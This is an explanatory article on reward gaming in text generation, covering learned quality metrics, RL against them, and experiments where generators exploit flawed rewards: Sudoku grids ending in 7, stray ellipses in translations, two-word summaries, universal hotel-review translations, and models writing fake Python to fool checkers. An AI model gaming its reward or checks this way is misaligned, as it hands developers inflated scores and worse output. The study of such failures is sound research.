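# Reward gaming in conditional text generation: how generation models exploit learned quality metrics

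## Learned quality metrics and how text generators are trained on them

Conditional text generation produces text from a given input, such as a translation from a source sentence or a summary from an article. The systems are mostly neural networks, and developers often tune them to raise an automatic quality score. This score usually comes from a second network that imitates human judges imperfectly. Tuning can therefore shift the generator towards texts that the second network overrates. When the score rises while the text gets worse, the failure is called reward gaming.

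A generator of this kind assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible output y given an input x. It builds y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole text is a product over tokens, or in logarithms a sum:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Ordinary training, known as maximum likelihood, raises the probability the network gives to each next token in human-written outputs. This leaves two mismatches. The network continues human text during training but its own text in use, and developers judge it by a quality score that training did not use. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how these mismatches led researchers, from the mid-2010s on, to train generators directly on the evaluation score.

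### How a program grades text

The oldest scores count shared words. BLEU, the long-time standard in translation, measures what fraction of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in a reference, a human-written translation of the same source. It also penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE does similar counting for summaries, and chrF counts runs of characters. These scores need no training, but they miss paraphrase, so a correct translation scores badly when its wording differs from the reference.

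Learned metrics predict human ratings instead of counting word matches. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) started from BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text. They made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by refilling masked words, translating the passages to another language and back, or deleting words. They first trained BERT to predict automatically computed signals for each pair of original and altered text, such as its BLEU score and whether one sentence implies the other. They then tuned it on human ratings, minimising the squared error between its output and the rating. They included the deletions to prepare the metric for "pathological" outputs such as empty or truncated text.

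BLEURT compares an output with a reference and ignores the source. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built COMET at the translation company Unbabel to use the source, the output and the reference. An encoder turns each text into a vector, and a small network predicts the human score from the products and differences of those vectors. A second version learns from rankings. Its training moves the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference than the worse one, by a set margin.

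Quality estimation metrics score a translation without a reference. The final model in *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) receives only the source and the translation. This makes it attractive as a training signal, because it can grade a translation of any sentence, including the vast majority that no human has translated. MetricX-25, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), works with or without a reference. The Google team trained it first on 0-to-100 ratings, mostly from non-experts, and then on a mixture of those ratings and scores that professional translators had produced by marking individual errors. They also added synthetic bad translations, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because the contest data contained too few.

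For open-ended tasks such as chat, developers more often ask people which of two answers they prefer. A preference reward model r turns such choices into a score. In the usual formulation, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the probability of the choices people actually made. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

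An LLM judge may need no training on ratings, because the developer can give a general-purpose large language model grading instructions along with the text. Human ratings can still influence the judge indirectly. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) built a cheap judge of this kind on OpenAI's gpt-5.4 and chose among prompts by how well the resulting scores separated good translations from bad ones in earlier human annotations.

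### How developers check the grader

The standard test of a learned metric is its agreement with human ratings held out from training. Much of the data comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs contests for translation systems and for metrics. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which is the number of output pairs that the metric and humans order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total. On the 2017 WMT data, Sellam and colleagues report an average tau of 0.625 for BLEURT and 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU. For English to German in 2019, the ranking version of COMET reached 0.427, compared with 0.248 for BLEU. The learned metrics clearly agreed with humans more than BLEU did, which is based on counting word matches, but a tau of 0.427 still means that about 29% of pairs were in the wrong order.

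A metric can rank whole translation systems well, because its errors average out over thousands of sentences, and still be poor at comparing translations of a single sentence. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found a wide gap between the two in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, had the highest system-level agreement with human judgements where references existed, at 0.849. On individual segments it scored 0.489, below even chrF at 0.554. Segment-level agreement is the relevant measure here because optimisation works on individual outputs.

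The same contest included sentinel-cand, a metric deliberately given only the translation as input. Without the source or a reference, it cannot detect when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning. Its segment-level agreement was 0.494, slightly higher than that of CometKiwi (0.484) and GPT-4.1. The 2025 test texts were unusually long and hard, and the organisers say they do not fully understand that year's rankings. Even so, a metric can evidently reach this level of agreement without checking whether the translation preserves the meaning of the source.

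Held-out data also becomes outdated. Sellam and colleagues warned of "quality drifts", in which translation systems improve and a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish the best systems of 2019. Optimising a generator against a metric causes a similar but faster drift, because the generator's output changes with every update while the metric stays fixed.

Metrics and reward models both take a text and estimate how good people would find it. Gehrmann argues that the two research fields have been building the same kind of tool without reading each other's work. In his sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. He also tested CometKiwi, a metric that was then three years old and had only 550 million parameters, on the hard translation questions of a benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick the translation that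 humans rated higher. CometKiwi was right 86% of the time from English to Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o. It did far worse on translations into English, with 59% against 77% when the source was Chinese, so the experiment is better evidence that metrics have been neglected than that they are generally superior.

A second experiment compared automatic ratings with human judgements of whether a summary's content is attributable to its article. A dedicated metric correlated with the human judgements at 0.59, and the best prompted model at 0.50. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of cases, more than the 73% agreement among the human raters. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text. If so, a second LLM judge is a weaker check on the first than it appears.

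### From measuring text to shaping it

Developers can use a metric to influence a generator's output at several points. The mildest method is data filtering, in which they score a pool of example texts and train the generator only on those that score well. The generator thus learns indirectly to produce the kind of text the metric scores highly. Garland and Berger designed their judge for such filtering.

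Best-of-n works at inference time, without changing the generator. It samples n outputs for the same input, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also samples many candidates, but keeps the one with the highest average similarity to the rest, as measured by a metric. Both methods bias evaluation when the evaluator is the same metric or a closely related one. For this reason, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) warns that its automatic rankings may favour systems that re-rank candidates with quality estimation or MBR.

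Reinforcement learning goes furthest, since it changes the generator itself. In its vocabulary the generator is a policy, π, and the score of an output is its reward, R(x, y). The aim is to maximise the expected reward E[R(x, y)] over outputs that the policy itself writes. Developers normally start from a model that maximum likelihood has already trained, here p₀, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

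J(π) = E[ R(x, y) − β ( log π(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) ) ]

The average of the term in round brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old model. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy favours texts to which the old model gave low probability. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. If β is zero, only the reward counts, and if β is very large, the policy hardly changes.

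Policy gradient methods carry out the maximisation by trial and error. The policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and the update makes the output's tokens more likely if the score is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower, in proportion to the difference. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used variant, limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, generates several outputs for each input and uses their average score as the expected score, so it needs no separate network to predict it. The difference from the average is usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

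All these updates use only the score, not the reason the output received it. A better translation and an output that happens to exploit the metric get the same reinforcement if their scores are equal. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, therefore treat the choice of algorithm as separate from gaming, because a better optimiser does not help if high rewards correspond to bad text.

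### Reward gaming

Pang and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward, which the system optimises, from the true reward, which is usually human judgement. They note that reward gaming commonly means that the proxy rises while the true reward falls or stays flat. For text generation, they use the term more broadly to mean that the model converges to high rewards during training while writing low-quality text with some undesirable pattern. They trace such patterns to annotation errors, accidental correlations in the rated data, and kinds of text that the rated data didn't cover.

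Some researchers prefer "reward gaming" to the more popular term "reward hacking" because the latter also covers reward tampering, where a system alters the reward itself, for instance by running code that modifies it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, find the distinction between gaming and tampering somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other bad behaviour. The distinction is clear for a translation model that only outputs sentences, because it cannot access the metric's code.

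Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Gehrmann concludes from the law that builders of metrics and of reward models should share their methods, but that a field that trains on its only metric has none left for evaluation.

Good results on held-out data give less protection against reward gaming than one might hope. Suppose a metric ranks translations perfectly, except that it scores outputs with a certain defect above everything else, though any human would reject them. If 0.1% of the generator's outputs have this defect, the metric still ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly, which is excellent by ordinary standards. A test set of 1,000 random outputs has a 37% chance of containing no defective ones.

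When the metric selects one of n independent samples, it selects a defective one if at least one is defective. The probability that at least one is defective is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Samples per input | Chance that the chosen output is defective |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | about 9.5% |
| 1,000 | about 63% |

Every row uses the same metric and the same generator. Real flaws are less regular, since a defect may be common for some inputs and absent for others, and it may not score higher than every good output. But selection always pushes in this direction.

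Reinforcement learning can go further. The policy that maximises the penalised objective above gives each output a probability proportional to p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). If all good outputs score the same and defective ones score higher by Δ, the odds of a defective output grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β). If 0.1% of outputs are defective under p₀, that share rises to half when Δ is about 6.9β and to roughly 96% when Δ is 10β. The penalty therefore limits defects well only when their score advantage is small relative to β.

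### Hackable pairs of rewards

One might hope to design a proxy that is merely coarser than the true reward and never contradicts it. Skalse and colleagues asked when that is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ that the two rank in opposite order:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected rewards under each function. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that pays 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but safe: no plan that earns more under the proxy is worth less to the owner. A proxy that pays for the attic alone is hackable, because it puts cleaning the attic above cleaning the two other rooms.

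The safe case depends on the robot having only a few possible plans. Skalse and colleagues studied sets of policies that contain an open region, meaning that the action probabilities can change slightly in every direction without leaving the set. They proved that two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not make an imperfect proxy unhackable, because that set still contains an open region. By the same reasoning, keeping the policy within a fixed KL distance of its starting model does not either, though both limits can reduce the damage.

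Skalse and colleagues' result does not extend to finite sets of policies, though later authors tend to quote it as if it were unconditional. Pang and colleagues, for example, summarise it as showing that non-trivial unhackable pairs do not exist. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition, that the policies' average patterns of behaviour must not all lie on one line. The proof gives developers little help, because it builds the proxy from the true reward, which they do not have.

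The impossibility theorem does not settle much about actual text generators either. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible beginnings of a text, so the policies it can express may not contain the open region that the theorem requires. For infinite sets without such a region, Skalse and colleagues found some examples where the theorem's conclusion holds and others where it fails. The definition of hackability also counts harmless disagreements, such as an excellent policy with a low proxy score that training would never come across, and it ignores how large a disagreement is. As they write, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Experiments are needed to show whether training reaches the policies on which proxy and true reward disagree, and how bad the text is when it does.

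## Three ways a learned reward fails, shown with Sudoku and translation

Pang and colleagues at New York University and Google DeepMind ran such experiments on deliberately small generators. In each one, they tested a reward model on held-out labelled texts, trained a generator against it and then evaluated the generator's output by other means. Most of the reward models did very well on the held-out texts, but every generator learned an undesirable behaviour.

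The failures of a learned reward have three causes. Annotation errors are dangerous when raters make the same mistake on a whole group of texts, for instance by approving every claim that comes with the words "according to Wikipedia". An accidental correlation can distort the reward even if all the ratings are right. If every rated translation that mentions the United Nations is good, a translation model could earn reward by surrounding the name with gibberish. The third cause is covariate shift, where the generator writes a kind of text that the raters never saw, so the data doesn't determine its score. This probably caused a 2017 failure in which a dialogue agent trained to negotiate drifted into incomprehensible sentences.

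### A puzzle that a program can check

A completed Sudoku is a 9 × 9 grid of digits in which no row, no column and none of the nine 3 × 3 boxes repeats a digit. Written out row by row, it is a text of 81 digits. Pang and colleagues gave their generator the first k digits, with k chosen at random between 36 and 80, and trained it to write the rest. An opening can have several correct continuations, just as a sentence can have several correct translations. If the opening covers only the first four rows, any valid solution yields eleven more, because one can swap rows five and six, reorder the last three rows, or do both without breaking a rule.

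Unlike translation, Sudoku also has a true reward that can be measured exactly and without raters, because a short program can check whether a grid is valid. The researchers could also control which misleading patterns the rated data contained, which they found difficult with real text. Although the checking program makes a learned reward unnecessary for Sudoku, they set it aside during training and used a small neural classifier instead. The reward was the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the grid was valid. The generator had only 43,000 parameters.

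### Labels that are wrong in a consistent way

For the annotation-error experiment, the researchers built a million examples, half labelled valid and half invalid. The half labelled valid included 500 invalid grids, 0.05% of the whole set. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other example did. This simulates raters who consistently misjudge one unusual kind of text, such as sentences on a rare topic.

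The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on 50,000 held-out examples. But when the researchers gave it 1,000 other invalid grids that ended in 7, it judged them all valid. The held-out test could hardly have revealed this flaw, because the random twentieth of the data used for the test contained about 25 planted grids with the same wrong label as in training. The test therefore counted the classifier's mistakes on those grids as correct answers.

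A generator trained by maximum likelihood on the half-million examples labelled valid, including the planted errors, completed 74.7% of grids correctly. This training gives every example equal weight, so the generator had little tendency to favour the one in a thousand that ended in 7. Under reinforcement learning against the classifier, the average reward rose above 0.8, but about 85% of outputs ended in 7 and the success rate stayed below 15% throughout training. A developer who saw only the reward of about 0.85 would have expected about 85% of the grids to be valid.

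The generator probably learned to end its grids in 7 because that is much easier than producing a valid grid. Valid grids also score close to 1, so the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty does not by itself explain why the generator would favor wrong grids ending in 7. But a valid output needs up to 45 correct digits in a row, and most of the grids that the generator sampled during reinforcement learning contained a mistake. These flawed grids score near 0 unless they end in 7, as they occasionally do, in which case they score near 1. The update then makes every digit of the high-scoring grid more likely. The digits in the middle differ from puzzle to puzzle, so their changes largely cancel out, but the final 7 is reinforced every time. It then appears in more samples, which reinforce it further.

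Once most outputs end in 7, nearly all of them receive the full reward, so the score no longer separates right digits from wrong ones. Putting a 7 in the final cell also makes the grid invalid whenever the last row, column or box already contains one.

A generator might also exploit the classifier by stopping early, so the researchers had included grids with missing digits as a fifth of the invalid examples. This worked, and the classifier accepted none of 1,000 incomplete grids ending in 7.

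The mislabeled examples, only 0.05% of the data, did damage because they were consistent and no other data contradicted them. In ordinary Sudokus, one grid in nine ends in 7. If the data had included such grids with correct labels, there would have been roughly 110,000 of them against the 500 errors, and the classifier would probably have learned to ignore the last digit. Pang and colleagues left them out, so every rated grid that ended in 7 was labeled "valid". Five hundred wrong labels scattered over the whole set would be a much milder problem.

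### Correct labels and an accidental shortcut

In the next Sudoku experiment, all the labels were correct. The rated data consisted of 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 randomly sampled invalid ones. The last nine digits of a valid grid form its last row, so they never repeat, but 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated digit there. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly by checking only the last row for repeats. The trained classifier scored 99.9% on its test.

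The researchers then sorted everything that the generator wrote in its first 1,500 training steps:

| Last nine digits | Valid grids | Invalid grids |
|---|---|---|
| With a repetition | 0 | 13,053 (average reward 0.670) |
| Without a repetition | 9,638 (average reward 0.999) | 123,645 (average reward 0.983) |

Of the outputs without a repetition, 92.8% were invalid. Training would not correct this, because avoiding a repetition raised the average score about twenty times as much as solving the rest of the puzzle. An invalid grid without a repetition scored 0.313 more on average than one with a repetition, and a fully valid grid scored only another 0.016 more.

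The shortcut does not explain why even invalid grids with a repetition earned 0.670 on average in the table, since the classifier had rejected nearly every such grid in its test. The generator's failed attempts presumably looked much more like real Sudokus than the random grids in the rated data did. If so, covariate shift also contributed, and the causes are less separate than the classification suggests. The table pools all 1,500 steps, so it does not show the shortcut spreading over time.

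Pang and colleagues did observe this spread in translation. They used a public set of Chinese-to-English translations in which professional annotators had marked up to five of the most serious errors in each text. From these marks they trained a scorer to predict, for every token, the probability that it lies outside any error. Pang and colleagues illustrate the training targets with a sentence about private enterprises, in which annotators had marked "advantageous" and "revolutionary base area" as errors. Those words get the target 0, and the correct words around them get 1. Such a reward looks better than a single score per sentence, since it tells the generator which words are at fault. (One line of the paper calls the reward the probability of an error, but this seems to be a slip, because the rest of the paper and the slides define it the other way round.)

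They then trained a translation model with 82.6 million parameters to maximise the sum of its token scores. The reward rose as intended, but the share of translations containing an ellipsis ("...") also rose, to more than three quarters. BLEU on the development set had been 23.1 after maximum-likelihood training, and it did not exceed 21.0 in any reinforcement learning run. The lower BLEU alone would be weak evidence of a decline, but stray ellipses in most translations are plainly a defect.

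The annotators had left 98.3% of ellipses unmarked, probably because a competent translator uses an ellipsis mostly where the source calls for one. The scorer evidently learned to treat ellipses as safe whether or not the source calls for them. Summing the token scores compounds the problem, because each token judged harmless can add as much as one point. Inserting an ellipsis is therefore an easy way to raise the score of any translation, good or bad.

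Other training runs produced different errors, such as using the word "conduct" in sentences where it made no sense. One source text reported that 66 countries and regions had found evidence of Zika transmission by mosquitoes since 2015. The model wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". "Conduct" makes up only 0.01% of the annotated tokens, and about 95% of its occurrences were free of errors. That rate may not be far above the average for all words, since most words in these translations lie outside any marked error. If so, it would have been hard to predict from the statistics of the rated data that the model would misuse "conduct" in particular.

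In another run, the model overused the phrase "in accordance with". A developer could ban each such phrase as it turns up, but the researchers suspect that the model would then start exploiting other features, including some that are harder to notice.

All these translation runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient β of 0.1. Pang and colleagues mention that a well-known project on chat assistants used 0.001, but the two values are hard to compare because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, which here grows with sentence length.

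### Text that the raters never saw

For covariate shift, the researchers built another set of 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all ending in 1. The classifier was 96.5% accurate on its test. It accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in another digit. When they trained a generator against this classifier, the reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the outputs were valid.

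A larger test set would not have helped, since every grid in it would also have ended in 1. The generator could produce unfamiliar grids without searching for them, because eight out of nine ordinary Sudokus end in another digit. The classifier's errors on these grids are more or less arbitrary at first, but training biases them towards accepting bad grids. When the classifier wrongly accepts a grid, the generator writes more like it, whereas a wrong rejection makes such grids rarer and so has little further effect.

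BLEURT, a learned translation metric, has a gap of this kind for long and repetitive text. Pang and colleagues measured repetition as the share of a text's three-token sequences that had already occurred in it. Of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 had a share above 40%, and about 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. They used a compressed version of BLEURT as the reward for a German-to-English translation model. As measured by BLEURT, the training succeeded, raising the average score on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5.

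On source sentences longer than 180 tokens, the translations became more repetitive as BLEURT scores rose. Human translations of such sentences have a repetition share of 12%. One output with a share of nearly 40% began as a garbled list of fictional orphans and ended by returning repeatedly to "and then, you know". BLEURT did not penalize the repetition. Over the first 45,000 training steps, long translations with more than 40% repetition had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with less than 20%.

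This difference is too small to have caused the change by itself, and the two averages come from different sentences. A generator can become repetitive even when repetition doesn't raise its reward. Looping is a common failure of neural generators, and a reward that doesn't penalize it removes one check on it. The KL penalty is a weak safeguard here because, as Pang and colleagues point out, models trained by maximum likelihood often give repetitive text a high probability. In their runs, the repetition persisted at larger values of β. They did not collect human ratings, so it is unclear whether translations of normal length got better or worse. BLEURT also has weaknesses beyond long sentences, since some fixed sentences score well against any reference.

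### Summaries of two words

The summarisation experiment builds on a task from *AgreeSum* (Pang, Lelkes and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper with the same first author. The task is to write a summary that contains only what all the news articles in a small cluster agree on. For each of 7,750 pairs of an article and a summary, five raters said whether the article contains all the information in the summary, and the majority decided.

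For the 2023 study, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on these ratings, achieving 79% accuracy, and used it to reward a 406-million-parameter summariser. More than 90% of the resulting summaries were at most two tokens long. The shortest summary in the rated data had seven tokens, so they classify this as covariate shift.

That label fits less well here than it does for the Sudoku grids. A two-word summary makes almost no claims that an article could fail to support, and the researchers concede that it is technically faithful. More ratings of very short summaries would probably have confirmed the high scores. The reward didn't measure how much a summary tells the reader, because nobody had asked the raters about that. A model easily learns to exploit this gap during training. Each additional statement might include something that one of the articles does not contain, so the model can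 make a high score more likely by shortening its summaries to almost nothing.

Pang, Lelkes and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2021. When they used the faithfulness reward alone, their summaries degenerated so badly that they left that version out of their results table. They added a discriminator, a second network trained to tell generated summaries from human-written ones. The summariser had to score well on the faithfulness classifier and also write text that the discriminator could not identify as generated. With both, human raters judged 66.0% of article-summary pairs faithful, compared with 54.0% for the best of the other systems that wrote their own sentences. The raters also found 96% of the summaries well written. The faithfulness classifier was only 79.5% accurate, so an imperfect reward can still improve summaries when something else prevents the worst gaming.

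The same paper reports a small case of over-optimisation. After training, the team generated several summaries for each cluster and kept the one that a larger version of the classifier labelled faithful to the most articles. The table gives the share of article-summary pairs labelled faithful by this larger classifier and by people.

| Candidates per cluster | Larger classifier | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
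| No selection | 62.8% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 68.2% | 63.3% |
| 16 | 70.5% | 63.8% |

The automatic score rose by almost eight points, while the human score fell slightly. Each percentage rests on 600 pairs, so that fall may be chance. The same selection did help systems that had never trained on a classifier. Choosing among eight candidates raised the human score of one such system from 50.7% to 59.3%. The summariser trained on the smaller classifier had apparently already made the improvements on which the classifiers and people agree. Selecting with the larger classifier did not add more of them, perhaps because it had learned from the same ratings.

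### How far the results reach

Pang and colleagues present their work as proof that reward gaming can happen in text generation, but they leave open how easily it happens in practice. They used no large language models, tried only a few tasks and one family of training algorithms, and did not test off-policy methods, which learn from existing outputs instead of fresh samples. In the Sudoku experiments, they chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest reward on validation data. This choice favours gaming, and they acknowledge that a stronger KL penalty might have produced a lower proxy reward and better grids.

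It is still unclear how large such effects are in deployed systems. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in theory how a bias shared by raters would pass into a reward model and then into a chat model, but notes that its size in real systems has not yet been measured. There is better evidence on whether the mechanism still occurs in larger models.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately biased the training data for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They took about 71,600 pairs of chat answers, removed those that contained a certain kind of formatting, such as lists or bold type, and added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had it. They then tested the model on pairs of answers that were identical except for the formatting. Without the added pairs, the model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. When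 the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, it preferred that version 77.5% of the time. For bold type, the same proportion of added pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

When researchers trained chat models against a reward model biased toward lists and bold type, both became more common. The effect was stronger with methods that keep sampling fresh answers during training than with a method that learns from one fixed batch. The same thing happened in the Sudoku experiment with the final 7, and in both cases the researchers had first removed the examples that might have contradicted the planted ones. Because a list does not make an answer wrong, this experiment is better evidence that training amplifies a bias than that it causes harm.

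*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the Sudoku design by using a task that a program can check exactly. The study trained language models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums of long decimal numbers and planted errors in an otherwise perfect checking program. Random errors did limited harm. Even when the program accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the smaller model reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the program accepted every answer that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model had learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result. Accepting every answer with the word "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%, since the model could open with that word and still do the sum. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

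To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all outputs y that contain t

Here A\*(y) is the score of y relative to other answers to the same question, calculated as in GRPO but with a perfect checker. If C(t) is positive, outputs with the pattern tend to be better than those without it. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model once for each of 51 three-token phrases, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Common phrases with a negative C(t) led to collapse. One of them was "reason step by", a fragment of the instructions, and the model repeated the instructions instead of answering. Phrases with a positive C(t) spread even if they were rare at first, because the model learned them along with correct answers, and its progress then stalled. Rare phrases with a negative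 C(t) faded away. "Let me verify" occurred in 5.9% of outputs at the start, and the flaw that rewarded it did almost no damage.

By this rule the final 7 should have faded too, since it was rare and clashed with correct solutions. It may have persisted because the small Sudoku generator sampled so few valid grids that a wrong grid ending in 7 scored better than most of its competitors, whereas the language models soon solved enough sums to earn reward with correct answers. The Sudoku classifier also accepted every full grid that ended in 7. When the arithmetic checker instead rewarded the word "python" in only half of the wrong answers that contained it, the model stopped exploiting the flaw and learned almost as well as under a perfect checker. Raters who make a particular mistake only some of the time may therefore do less harm than the Sudoku result suggests.

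Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and came to a similar view. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it even if they are rare at first. Some of the collapses they list resemble the two-word summaries. In one study, the model learned to answer with only "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases because an LLM judge accepted this as correct. In another, five out of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved. The evidence comes mostly from one model family, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

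Some loopholes don't grow. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of programming tasks whose tests let some incorrect programs pass. These accidental flaws inflated the reward during training, but the model did not come to rely on them over 800 steps, and its accuracy on held-out problems was unaffected.

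## Translations that score well against any reference

Pang and colleagues obtained repetitive translations with BLEURT, but these at least began from their source sentences. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a more serious weakness in the same metric in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained an English-to-German model to score well on BLEURT until it translated hundreds of different sentences into the same remarks about a hotel. BLEURT rated these remarks highly whatever the correct translation was, and Yan and colleagues call such an output a universal translation. They trained translation models on metrics mainly to expose the metrics' flaws.

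### Minimum risk training

Their training method predates learned metrics such as BLEURT. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it from older statistical systems. For a source sentence x with reference y\*, the generator proposes a small set S of candidate translations. A loss Δ(y, y\*) measures how bad each candidate is, and is usually just the metric's score with a minus sign. Training then minimises the risk, which is the expected loss over the candidates:

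Risk(x) = Σ Q(y | x) · Δ(y, y\*), summed over all y in S

Q(y | x) = p(y | x)ᵅ / Σ p(y′ | x)ᵅ, summed over all y′ in S

The exponent α controls how strongly the weights Q favour candidates to which the generator already assigns high probability. Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates that score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. The risk is −0.50 with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and falls to −0.83 with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. As in GRPO, an update favours candidates that score above the group's average, though here the average is weighted. The metric only has to return a number, so it can be a word count or a neural network.

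Shen and colleagues trained a translation model on BLEU and gained up to 7.2 BLEU points on Chinese-to-English test sets. Two evaluators compared 100 translations from before and after this training, and preferred the new version in about 54% of cases and the old one in about 23%. Training on an imperfect metric can therefore improve translations, but the training objective has no KL penalty to limit gaming.

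### Six metrics as training targets

Yan and colleagues compared BLEU, BLEURT and COMET with three other metrics. BERTScore matches words in the output with words in the reference by comparing their vectors from a pre-trained network. BARTScore rates a text by the probability that BART, a text-generating network, assigns to it. UniTE, like BLEURT and COMET, was trained on human ratings, and the researchers ran it with and without the source sentence.

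They first trained ordinary translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. Then they continued training each model on one metric at a time and recorded how its scores on all the other metrics changed. Each update used 12 candidates from beam search, a procedure that builds several of the most probable translations in parallel. From each run they kept the version that scored highest on the optimised metric, as a developer who trusted that metric would.

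In most runs, the other metrics rose too or fell moderately. In the English to German run under BLEURT, however, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero and COMET turned negative. The model produced the same text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. It begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (roughly, "location of the hotel was basically excellent"), then praises the staff, using a garbled word for "helpful". A version that differs only in a capital letter appeared 386 times, so the two texts made up 36% of outputs.

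BLEURT gives the hotel text 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when it is "a". Yan and colleagues used BLEURT-20, on which 0 means a random output and 1 a perfect one, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The average score rose as such texts replaced real translations, so BLEURT evidently scored them higher than much of what the model had written before. The repetitive translations in the earlier experiment had a far smaller advantage.

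BARTScore led to a collapse in five of the six directions. From German to English, the model's two most frequent outputs were the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times, and it produced them 141 and 137 times. The damage was small only from Finnish to English, where BLEU fell by 8%.

A more conventional robustness test could easily have missed this. Huang (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, altered words and characters in existing translations and found that BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET tend to penalize the damage too heavily. Training against BLEURT exposed the opposite error, where the metric scores bad translations too highly.

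### Why the metrics accept such text

Yan and colleagues blame skewed training data for the problem with BLEURT. The English-German corpus behind their translation model contains many hotel reviews with similar wording, which makes such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT doesn't penalize these sentences because its training data comes from the same corpus.

The reviews explain well why the text is about a hotel, but not why BLEURT scores it highly against any reference. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that the multilingual version of BLEURT was trained on 479,000 rated translations from earlier WMT contests, with additional synthetic sentences from Wikipedia for training smaller versions. A direct link to the hotel reviews is therefore doubtful. The same corpus was also used for German to English, where BLEURT caused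 no collapse. Yan and colleagues did not test their explanation by removing the reviews or retraining BLEURT on more balanced data. Covariate shift may be a better explanation, since the hotel text has missing articles and strings of abbreviations that were probably rare in the rated translations.

For BARTScore, the researchers blame the way the score is calculated, because networks that generate text often give repetitive text, such as a string of "Mallorca!", a high probability. This explanation has better support. When the researchers switched to a variant that measures only how probable the reference is given the output, the model instead found suffixes it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. This is expected if the formula is at fault, because the variant doesn't measure how probable the output itself is. The way the score is calculated doesn't explain the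 BLEURT collapse, since COMET and UniTE also predict human ratings directly and did not collapse.

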